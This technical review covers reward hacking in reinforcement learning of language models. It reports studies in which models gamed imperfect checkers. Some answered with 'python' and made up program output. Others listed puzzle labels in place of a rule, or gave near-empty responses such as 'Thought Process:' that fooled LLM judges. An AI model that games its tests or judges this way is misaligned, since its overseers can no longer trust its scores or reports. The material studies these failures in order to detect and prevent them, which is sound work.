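| Chance that the starting model's error exceeds t | t | How often the new policy seeks such errors | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 1,000 | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 |
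| e^(−t) (light tail) | 1,000 | 1% | about 10 | about 10 |
| e^(−t) (light tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | about 10 | about 10 |

With a heavy tail, the policy can keep its gain and make the penalty arbitrarily small by choosing rarer and more extreme errors. With a light tail, choosing such errors hardly changes the penalty for the same gain. Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed proxy reward with a finite average, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, such policies do no better on it than the starting model. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, but the name is stronger than the result warrants, because the theorem does not show that the agent loses any true reward. It therefore does not establish the third premise.

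*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how optimising a proxy remains useful when the true goal has a heavier tail than the proxy's error. As the error's tail gets heavier, optimisation becomes useless and then, in some cases, harmful.

Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper limit and if the true reward and the error are both light-tailed and independent of each other. Independence is a strong assumption. If a checker makes errors only on mediocre responses, for example, the highest scores will go mostly to mediocre responses with large errors. Selecting for high scores will then not find the best responses, even if the errors are light-tailed and average zero.

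The researchers then examined two openly available reward models. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score another 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Most of the results looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score unusually highly. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise a policy's average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. A better search might find worse errors, but heavy tails seem unlikely to explain most of the trouble with reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the cause is errors that depend on the quality of the response.

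A checker that only passes or fails a response cannot have heavy-tailed errors, because no score exceeds 1. This rules out catastrophic Goodhart for a simple answer matcher or test suite, but either can still pass incorrect responses.

### Staying close to behaviour where the proxy works

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it tracks their actual goal for the kinds of behaviour they have in mind. In a traffic simulation with a few self-driving cars, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two go together in ordinary traffic. But an agent trained to maximise average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

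Their definition requires a *reference policy*, such as a model of normal human driving. A proxy qualifies only if its correlation with the true reward, r, is positive over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. The definition therefore includes the third premise, and whether a policy counts as reward hacking depends on the reference policy chosen. For example, the CoastRunners boat did worse than a competent racer, but perhaps no worse than a random controller that also never finishes.

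From this definition they derived a guarantee:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how far the new policy's mix of states and actions has moved from the reference policy's mix. It is infinite if the new policy does anything the reference policy never does. Suppose r is 0.6 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1.21, the true reward rises by at least 0.2 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound allows it to fall by up to one standard deviation.

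The formula suggests maximising the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The penalty is weaker when the proxy correlates better with the true reward. This penalty differs from the usual KL penalty in two ways. First, it compares the agent with the reference policy on the situations they reach as well as the actions they choose. In a simulation of diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin at each step is a small change in each action, but it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two comparisons are equivalent. Second, χ² penalises behaviour that is very rare under the reference policy much more heavily than KL does.

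Laidlaw and colleagues compared the methods in five environments. In the language-model experiment, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
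| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy alone did worse than the reference policy in all five environments, so all three premises held in each. Adding the χ² penalty made it do better than the reference policy, though in the pandemic simulation the gain was only a small part of that from training on the true reward. The results also somewhat overstate how well each penalty would work in practice, because they use its best strength. A designer who cannot see the true reward has no sure way to find that strength or to calculate r.

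Later work addresses some of these weaknesses. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) argues that existing methods depend heavily on the designer's choice of proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct the proxy, and proves that optimising the repaired proxy yields a policy no worse than the reference policy. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergences, one of which is χ² on a different scale. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting such a divergence also limits how far the proxy reward can rise, which closes the loophole that Kwa and colleagues found.

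### From a possible loss to an actual one

The theorems establish that for almost any imperfect proxy, some change raises the score but lowers the true reward, not that a given training run will make that change. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and their definition deliberately assumes nothing about how an agent moves from one policy to another. Kwa and colleagues proved that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist, but they expect that ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely produce a different policy.

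Moya and colleagues derived the exact condition under which training against a pass-or-fail checker lowers correctness, assuming an idealised, noise-free run and a checker that never rejects a correct answer. Correctness falls whenever the model loses more correct answers by shifting towards wrong answers the checker accepts than it gains by passing the check more often. Whether a real run reaches that point depends on which ones these are and how readily the model produces them.

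## Random errors and patterned errors in the feedback

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a checker accepts every answer. The checker is wrong about only 10% of the answers, but the model can learn nothing from its marks because every response gets the same score. A second checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. It is wrong about 11% of the same answers, yet it still gives correct answers higher scores on average. The error rate alone is therefore a poor measure of feedback, because it also matters which responses the errors favour and whether the model can learn to produce more of them.

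An error is *random* if it depends on nothing in the response except whether the response is correct. It is *patterned*, or systematic, if it depends on some other feature of the task or response, such as a keyword or a format. A patterned false positive is *exploitable* if the model can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce it. Egashira and colleagues point out that random error rates stay the same throughout training, while patterned error rates can change as the model learns to trigger or avoid the errors.

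### Random errors and the index J

Let a be the false positive rate and b the false negative rate. A correct response then has an expected score of 1 − b, and a wrong one has an expected score of a. The difference is

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b,

which statisticians call Youden's index. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, a correct response scores 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so J is 0.7. A perfect checker has a J of 1. A checker that tosses a coin has a J of 0, and one that favours wrong answers has a negative J.

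Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO does with such marks. In a large group, the average advantage of the correct responses exceeds that of the wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. When half the responses are correct, this gap is 2 for a perfect checker and about 1.4 for the checker with a J of 0.7. The update still points the right way, but with about 70% of the force. If p is the probability of a wrong answer to a prompt and η is the learning rate, the simplest version of their model gives

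dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. Wrong answers disappear over time if J is positive, show no systematic change if it is zero, and replace correct answers if it is negative. As long as J is positive, random errors affect how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. With a J of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps.

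The prediction has two exceptions. A model that never answers a prompt correctly (p = 1) cannot start learning, even from a perfect checker. If training includes a KL penalty, the model settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers that depends on J, so random errors also lower its final accuracy.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems and flipping the test results at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt. The table gives the averages of five runs after 1,410 steps.

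| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicted it would. But training stopped while the runs with a positive J were still improving, so the experiment does not show that they would have caught up with the clean run.

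The two checkers with a J of 0.3 also gave different results, and false positives did more harm than false negatives. The J/σ formula may explain this. For a model that is right about 13% of the time, the gap in advantage is about 1.6 if all the errors are false negatives, but only 0.7 if they are all false positives. A checker whose only errors are false negatives accepts few responses, all of them correct, so each accepted response gets a large advantage.

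### How much random error a model can tolerate

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained the larger Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the marks on a random share of them. With marks reversed on 40% of the problems, J is only 0.2, but the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when no marks were reversed. With marks reversed on 50% of the problems, J is zero and training failed, as Rad and colleagues' theory would predict.

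Meta's Llama-3.1-8B did much worse, collapsing with 30% of questions reversed, according to Gupta and Joshi, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed it down. J describes only the checker, so it cannot explain why one model keeps learning despite errors that make another collapse. Lv and colleagues think the model must already reason well when this training begins.

How the errors are grouped also matters. Lv and colleagues reversed all the marks for a question together, and expected that reversing individual marks would do little beyond slowing the training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that reversing individual marks did more damage. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and reversed 10% of the marks. The best score averaged 0.900 with clean marks, 0.891 when they reversed all the marks for a question together, and 0.864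 (from only two runs) when they reversed individual marks.

Reversing every mark in a group flips the sign of every advantage. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to 80% of its size. Reversing single marks can also create a signal where there should be none. If all four answers to a question are correct, reversing all four marks leaves every advantage at zero, but reversing one gives that answer an advantage of −1.73 and the other three +0.58 each.

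Gupta and Joshi cite larger losses in other experiments, by El Mansouri and colleagues, where random errors lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty, either of which can cause a model that learns more slowly to finish with lower accuracy. They also left out *clipping*, a common limit on how far one update can change the model. Adding clipping back in a short test recovered about 6 points.

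Mistakes in an answer key are patterned errors, because the key rewards the same wrong answer every time the question comes up. Earlier work had suggested that training on "100% incorrect" answers lowers performance by only about 5%. In a blog post on this research, the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) reports that many of those answers were correct, and that truly wrong ones lower performance by more than 9%. Gupta and Joshi put the loss from this kind of error at 1.5 points when 10% of the answers are wrong and 9.8 points when all of them are.

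### Why random rewards sometimes help

Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, even though J is zero for random rewards and training on them should bring no systematic improvement. Gupta and Joshi, who report these figures, add that Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

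Researchers disagree about why models can improve when trained on random rewards. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which they say biases the update even when the rewards are random and so strengthens habits the model already has. One of Qwen's habits, reasoning in the style of computer code, happens to suit mathematics problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation and treats clipping under random rewards mainly as a control on how varied the model's responses are. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the paper argues that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a learning signal, and that models outside the Qwen family can gain too.

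Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gain on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not for a Llama model. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model completed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama. On a fresh benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

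Memorisation does not seem to explain everything. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards also helped on some logic tasks, if the model was already good at that kind of task. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo model with random rewards on strings of random tokens, which contain no problem to remember. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and the same pattern appeared in a Qwen and a Llama model. Even random rewards will sometimes reinforce a useful way of working that the instruction has brought out.

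These explanations can all be partly true, and in each one the gain comes from something the model had before training. A higher benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the feedback was good, especially if the benchmark is older than the model.

Lv and colleagues got a similar result from a non-random reward that ignored correctness. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B 0.025 points each time it used one of 40 phrases such as "First I need to", with a penalty for repetition. Its accuracy on MATH-500 reached 70.21%, then declined. The model had started to reconsider its work repeatedly, sometimes after finding the correct answer, and ran out of space before stating a final answer. The phrases went along with good reasoning at first, but the model kept earning points for them after they had stopped helping.

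### Planting errors in a perfect checker

Egashira and colleagues tested which patterns of error do harm by adding one error at a time to their exact checker for decimal sums. They trained two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo3-7B, on sums of three to six numbers. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step. They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when trained with the exact checker.

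Afterwards they gave each trained model 500 new questions. The table shows how often a single response was correct.

| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
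| Rejects correct answers that lack this marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, though OLMo finished well below the result it reached with an error-free checker when the checker rejected half its correct answers. False negatives based on format had a similar effect. The model first dropped the format that the checker rejected, then learned addition much as before.

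An extreme version of the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. At first it rejected almost everything, so J was close to zero. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, after which the checker marked its answers accurately. OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language-detection software. Both models then improved at arithmetic, so the false negatives only delayed them. False negatives can do lasting harm if the model cannot avoid them. For example, a model cannot learn a subject from a checker that rejects every answer on it.

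False positives for near misses caused a *plateau*, in which accuracy improves and then levels off below the clean result. Both models soon learned to get close to the true value. By about step 50 the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so the answers in almost every group got the same verdict and the models could learn little more from them. Getting close does not interfere with adding correctly, and the models kept what they had learned.

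The keyword "Certainly" also led to a plateau. The model put the word at the start of its response and then worked through the sum as usual, mostly correctly. The checker again soon accepted almost everything, and Qwen ended at 64.3%.

With "python", training collapsed. Qwen ended at 0.6%, compared with 20.6% before training and 85.6% when trained with the exact checker. Egashira and colleagues found that the models had changed how they answered, rather than just adding the word to their usual answers. In their example, the model writes that it will use Python, writes a short program for the sum, and then makes up the program's output, giving about −33.05 when the correct answer is 79.637.

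This can happen because of how GRPO calculates advantages. Early in training, an ordinary response is correct about one time in five, while a response containing "python" always passes. In a group with both kinds, the "python" response usually gets a positive advantage. That advantage applies to the whole response, so training reinforces the code and the invented output along with the word. Once every response contains "python", they all pass, and correct answers no longer get a higher advantage than wrong ones.

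This checker would have scored well in an audit before training. It never rejected a correct answer, and it accepted few wrong ones at first because the models rarely wrote "python", so J started close to 1. With no false negatives, J could never fall below zero, so accuracy would not have fallen if the errors had been random.

### Conditional advantage

The difference between "Certainly" and "python" lies in the behaviour that comes with each word. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t:

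C(t) = (1/|S_t|) × sum of A*(y) over all responses y in S_t.

Here S_t is the set of responses that contain the trigger, |S_t| is the number of them, and A*(y) is the advantage that response y would get from a perfect judge. The value is positive if responses with the trigger are better than average at the real task, and negative if they are worse. Suppose two responses in a group of four are correct, so a perfect judge would give each of them an advantage of +1 and the other two −1. If the trigger appears only in the two correct responses, its conditional advantage is +1. If it appears in one correct and one wrong response, the value is 0.

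The researchers tested whether this number predicts the outcome, using three-word phrases as triggers. They collected 9,216 responses from the untrained model and looked for phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. Discarding phrases that contained symbols left 148. They took all 29 with a positive conditional advantage and 22 chosen at random from the 119 with a negative one. For each of these 51 phrases, they trained a separate model with a checker that accepted any answer containing the phrase. Four of the 51 show the range of outcomes.

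| Phrase | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | To describe each addition with the phrase |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | To use the phrase while adding correctly |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | To answer correctly without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | To repeat the instructions instead of answering |

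Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to produce a plateau, whether they were common or rare at the start. Even a rare one spread, because it came with correct answers that would have earned a reward anyway. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common, but rare ones did no harm and tended to disappear as the model learned to add. The last two phrases in the table have almost the same conditional advantage, yet one run finished close to the clean result and the other near zero.

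Gupta and Joshi describe the damage as following conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency, but Egashira and colleagues report only that the two quantities together predict the outcome, not that they multiply. Their "rare" phrases still appeared in about one response in twenty, so the experiment does not cover exploits that a model would almost never produce by chance.

Because both quantities depend on the model, the same flaw can be exploitable for one model and harmless for another. Egashira and colleagues repeated the tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. It never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw involving that word had no effect. But marking near misses as correct, which had only stalled the other models, made this model's training collapse at every tolerance tested except 0.01%. The researchers suggest that rewarding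 near misses taught this model nothing useful because it could already get close to the right answer.

Some patterns are also hard for models to match. When the checker accepted wrong answers of a certain length, this only delayed learning in most runs. The damage was greatest for lengths around 300, the length at which answers settled under the exact checker too. How reliably the checker accepts a pattern also matters. When it accepted "python" answers only half the time, the models did not exploit the word and learned almost normally. When it accepted them 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy fell, then began to recover after about 100 steps. One likely reason is that a model that adds well passes more often than one relying on an unreliable trick, although it must first learn to add well.

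### A lower error rate that did more damage

Egashira and colleagues also tested a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, either too high or too low. This checker makes strictly fewer errors than the two-sided one on any set of answers. Yet the models trained with it did worse, especially OLMo, whose training collapsed instead of levelling off.

The two-sided range gives the same reward for an error in either direction, so the reward doesn't push the model in one direction. The one-sided range accepts a slight overestimate but rejects a slight underestimate, which pushes the model steadily away from the true value. The one-sided checker is therefore the worse of the two, even though it has the lower error rate and would have been chosen on that basis.

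The researchers then brought back the exact checker for some of the steps. Using it once every 10 steps was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but it barely slowed the collapse caused by "python". They could prevent that collapse only by using the exact checker every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. The flawed checker accepted all of these answers and so had no further effect, and the models learned only from the exact checker.

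### How far the pattern holds

These results come from a single arithmetic task with errors that the researchers designed, and most of the models were small. Within those limits, the results are fairly robust, since the same three outcomes appeared across three random seeds, two variants of the training method and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Real checkers are likely to have several flaws at once, and these can interact in surprising ways. When Egashira and colleagues combined the "Certainly" flaw with the rejection of English, Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped writing "Certainly" and learned with only a delay, while OLMo collapsed completely.

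Gupta and Joshi's review of 58 studies supports the broad pattern and concludes that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. Random errors mostly slow learning, whereas exploitable false positives cause plateaus or collapse, including with real model judges. Patterned errors that the model cannot trigger either gradually reduce accuracy or do little damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), for instance, incomplete test suites rewarded some faulty programs, but these programs did not become more common during training.

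The review does not provide fully independent support, because Gupta and Joshi took the distinction between random and patterned errors from Egashira and colleagues and used it to sort the other studies. The review's evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. For agents that carry out long tasks, Gupta and Joshi found audits of the checkers but no studies of how training on those checkers affects the agents.

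## What tests, model judges and human approval fail to catch

Egashira and colleagues knew the flaws in their checkers because they had planted them. Developers usually work with flaws that nobody chose, and these differ between kinds of checker. On MATH-500, for example, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based answer matcher produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model judge produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

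### Answer matchers

In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that answer matchers accepted were correct. But the matchers accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, and 35% to 58% on general science questions. An audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct and mostly differed from the answer key in language, format or notation. Acceptance also depends on settings, with four configurations of widely used matchers accepting from 53.8% to 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

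Models trained with a matcher learn to write answers in the format it recognises, for example by adding the formula box that the Math-Verify software looks for. This habit is mostly harmless because matchers rarely reward wrong answers, though one accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Matchers also reject some correct answers, which lowers the scores of models trained with them. In one comparison, models scored 51.82 when trained with an ordinary matcher and 54.46 when a second checker accepted correct answers that the matcher had rejected.

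Checking only an answer leaves the reasoning behind it untested. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured this using decisions that followed known rules, so an exact program could determine whether an explanation of a decision was faithful. A checker that looked only at the outcome chose the unfaithful explanation 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. A stricter but still imperfect checker chose wrongly 20.8% of the time. In every replication run, models trained with the stricter checker earned less true reward than models trained on the exact program's scores.

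### Listing the labels instead of finding the rule

A rule-based checker can also measure the wrong thing without making any errors. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". Because the same rule can be written in many ways, the checker applies the answer to the trains in the puzzle instead of comparing it with a key. It accepts the answer if every train gets the right label.

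A list of the eastbound trains passes this check as well as a rule does, but it is useless for any train outside the puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano gave answers like this on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles (74%) and found a real rule on only 3%.

Misreading seems an unlikely explanation, since the instructions asked for the underlying pattern in the trains' attributes. GPT-5 once wrote its list as a rule, in which a train is eastbound if it has this particular car, or that one, and so on. Helff and colleagues take this as a sign of pressure to conceal the shortcut, but GPT-5 could equally have been trying to give the answer in the requested format.

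To find such answers, the researchers wrote a second check that changes the names of the trains and cars but keeps their colours and other attributes. The new puzzle has the same logical structure, so a real rule still works, but a list fails because it refers to trains that no longer exist. The model answers only once, and the researchers need no access to its reasoning or internals. The check would miss a list that described every eastbound train in full without using names.

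None of the models without RLVR training, such as GPT-4o, listed the labels. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo-3 models with RLVR training did not list them either. OLMo-3.1 provides stronger evidence. It had the same training as the larger of those two models, but for longer, and it listed labels on 13 of 1,000 puzzles. Reasoning for longer also made lists more common. GPT-5 mini produced none at its lowest effort setting, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high, mostly on puzzles that were harder than average.

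To test the cause directly, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the original check and one with the renaming check. The model trained with the original check improved on both checks at a similar rate until about step 250. After that, its score on the original check kept rising while its score on the renaming check levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10 by the end. The model trained with the renaming check showed almost no gap. This is one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle, but the runs differed only in the checker.

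Formal proof checking has a similar limitation. The proof checker Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five proof benchmarks with 4,833 findings, including statements that were vacuously true and others that were impossible to prove.

### Why a leaky test suite did little harm

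MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, has only about three tests per exercise, while its extended version, MBPP+, has about 105. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* sampled programs from a small coding model before training it. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extra ones.

They then trained the model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 exercises for 400 steps. The original tests set the reward in five runs, and the extra tests set it in five others. Reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. If the model had got the extra reward by learning to write faulty code, it should have done worse on new exercises. Both versions of the model improved, and on 292 held-out exercises scored with extra tests, the version trained with the original tests finished just 0.20 points behind the other. They could rule out a gap of more than 0.75 points with 95%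 confidence.

Only part of the surplus came from mistakes in the original tests. The researchers checked all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward but failed the extra tests, and confirmed that 48% were wrong. Many of the others had failed because of things like defective extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

That still leaves a steady reward for wrong programs. But GRPO gives every accepted program in a group the same advantage, so training pushes specifically towards wrong programs only when all the accepted programs are wrong. This happened in about 12% of groups with at least one accepted program.

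Even in those groups, there was no general trick to learn. The word "python" fooled Egashira and colleagues' checker on any question, but each gap in the MBPP tests belongs to a single exercise. The accepted programs looked like honest attempts with a bug. In the largest recurring set of accepted errors, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different. The mistakes were also there before training, so the tests in effect failed to correct them rather than creating new ones. For 9 of 11 recurring errors, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted errors as among the trained models'.

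Two other small models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B, went through the same experiment and were later trained for 800 steps. The share of groups in which every accepted program was wrong did not grow in either model. This is good evidence that exploitation was not growing in DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, but the test was weaker for Llama-3.2-1B, with a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four percentage points.

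This result comes from small models writing short functions, and it may not carry over to a capable agent that can search for gaps in the tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of repair tasks from real software projects. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which an automated attacker looked for patches that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests. It found one on 18.4% of sampled tasks in a single attempt, and on 28.5% when it could keep trying. Adding tests does not necessarily solve the problem. When language models wrote tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

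### Judges that accept an empty answer

Language models can judge responses that simple rules can't. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a serious weakness in these judges, discovered when a training run collapsed. The run trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged each response by comparing it with a reference answer and replying yes or no. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94.26% of the trained model's responses were just the words "Thought Process:", and most of the others were a single line promising to solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

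The researchers then tried ten such responses on a range of judges, using five sets of questions. Some were a single space or punctuation mark, and others were openings such as "Solution" in various languages. The judges had the correct answer in their prompts, and the general-purpose ones also had an instruction to reject unclear or incomplete solutions. The table compares how often the judges accepted these responses with their accuracy on VerifyBench, a standard test of how well judges assess ordinary answers.

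| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Empty responses accepted, on average | Highest rate for one response on one question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |

Qwen2.5-72B was almost as accurate as GPT-o1 on ordinary answers but accepted empty ones eleven times as often. Ordinary accuracy tests contain few empty responses, so they cannot reveal the problem. The larger Qwen judge was also much easier to fool than the smaller one. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves, then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. Consistent with this, removing the question from the prompt cut the larger Qwen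 model's acceptance of empty responses from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended questions, so there must be another cause as well.

These judges are all at least a year old, but the same weakness has appeared in later training experiments. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which 5 of 10 runs against a yes-or-no judge collapsed on mathematics problems, mostly into empty responses, within about 170 steps. Chance seems to play a part in whether a model finds an exploit, so one run without a collapse is weak evidence that the judge is safe. An opening phrase may be an especially easy exploit to find, because a model that already starts its answers that way only has to stop early.

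Fine-tuning a model judge for its task can make its rewards less reliable. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared several judges and a rule-based matcher in mathematics training, using GPT-4o as the trusted judge to score 1,000 responses at each checkpoint. When a fine-tuned judge set the reward, the reward eventually rose away from GPT-4o's score, near step 450 according to Gupta and Joshi. The rule-based matcher and a small judge without this fine-tuning remained stable. Empty responses can fool GPT-4o too, so its scores may understate the gap.

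Judges can also lean towards rejection. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses in one test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. This is a reason to measure a particular judge's errors instead of assuming they are typical.

### Misapplied rubrics and incomplete ones

Where there is no single correct answer, developers often give the judge a *rubric*, a list of criteria with a weight for each. The score is the weight of the criteria that the response meets, divided by the total weight. (If a criterion describes a fault, the response earns its weight by avoiding the fault.)

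Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for naming the warning signs, 3 for advising a visit to a doctor, and 2 for stating both the dose of a drug and how often to take it. A response that leaves out only how often to take the drug should score 8 out of 10, so a judge that awards it 10 has misapplied the rubric. Another response meets all three criteria but adds a false claim about side effects. The judge correctly gives it 10, because the rubric doesn't penalize false claims. A better judge would correct only the first score.

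Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Their reference panel was three leading models from different companies. At regular intervals, they counted the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit but all three panel models rejected. To find what the rubric missed, they also asked strong judges to compare, without using the rubric, responses from before and after training.

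| Training questions and judge | Verdicts that were wrong acceptances, before training | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected | Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak judge | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% | −2.26 |
| Medical, strong judge | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | −0.95 |
| Science, weak judge | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% | −1.65 |
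| Science, strong judge | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend | −0.31 |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the model's apparent improvement was not real. Its score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The judge often gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the response never stated, or accepted anything on the right topic. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many. Training produced more of the existing kinds of exploit but no new kinds.

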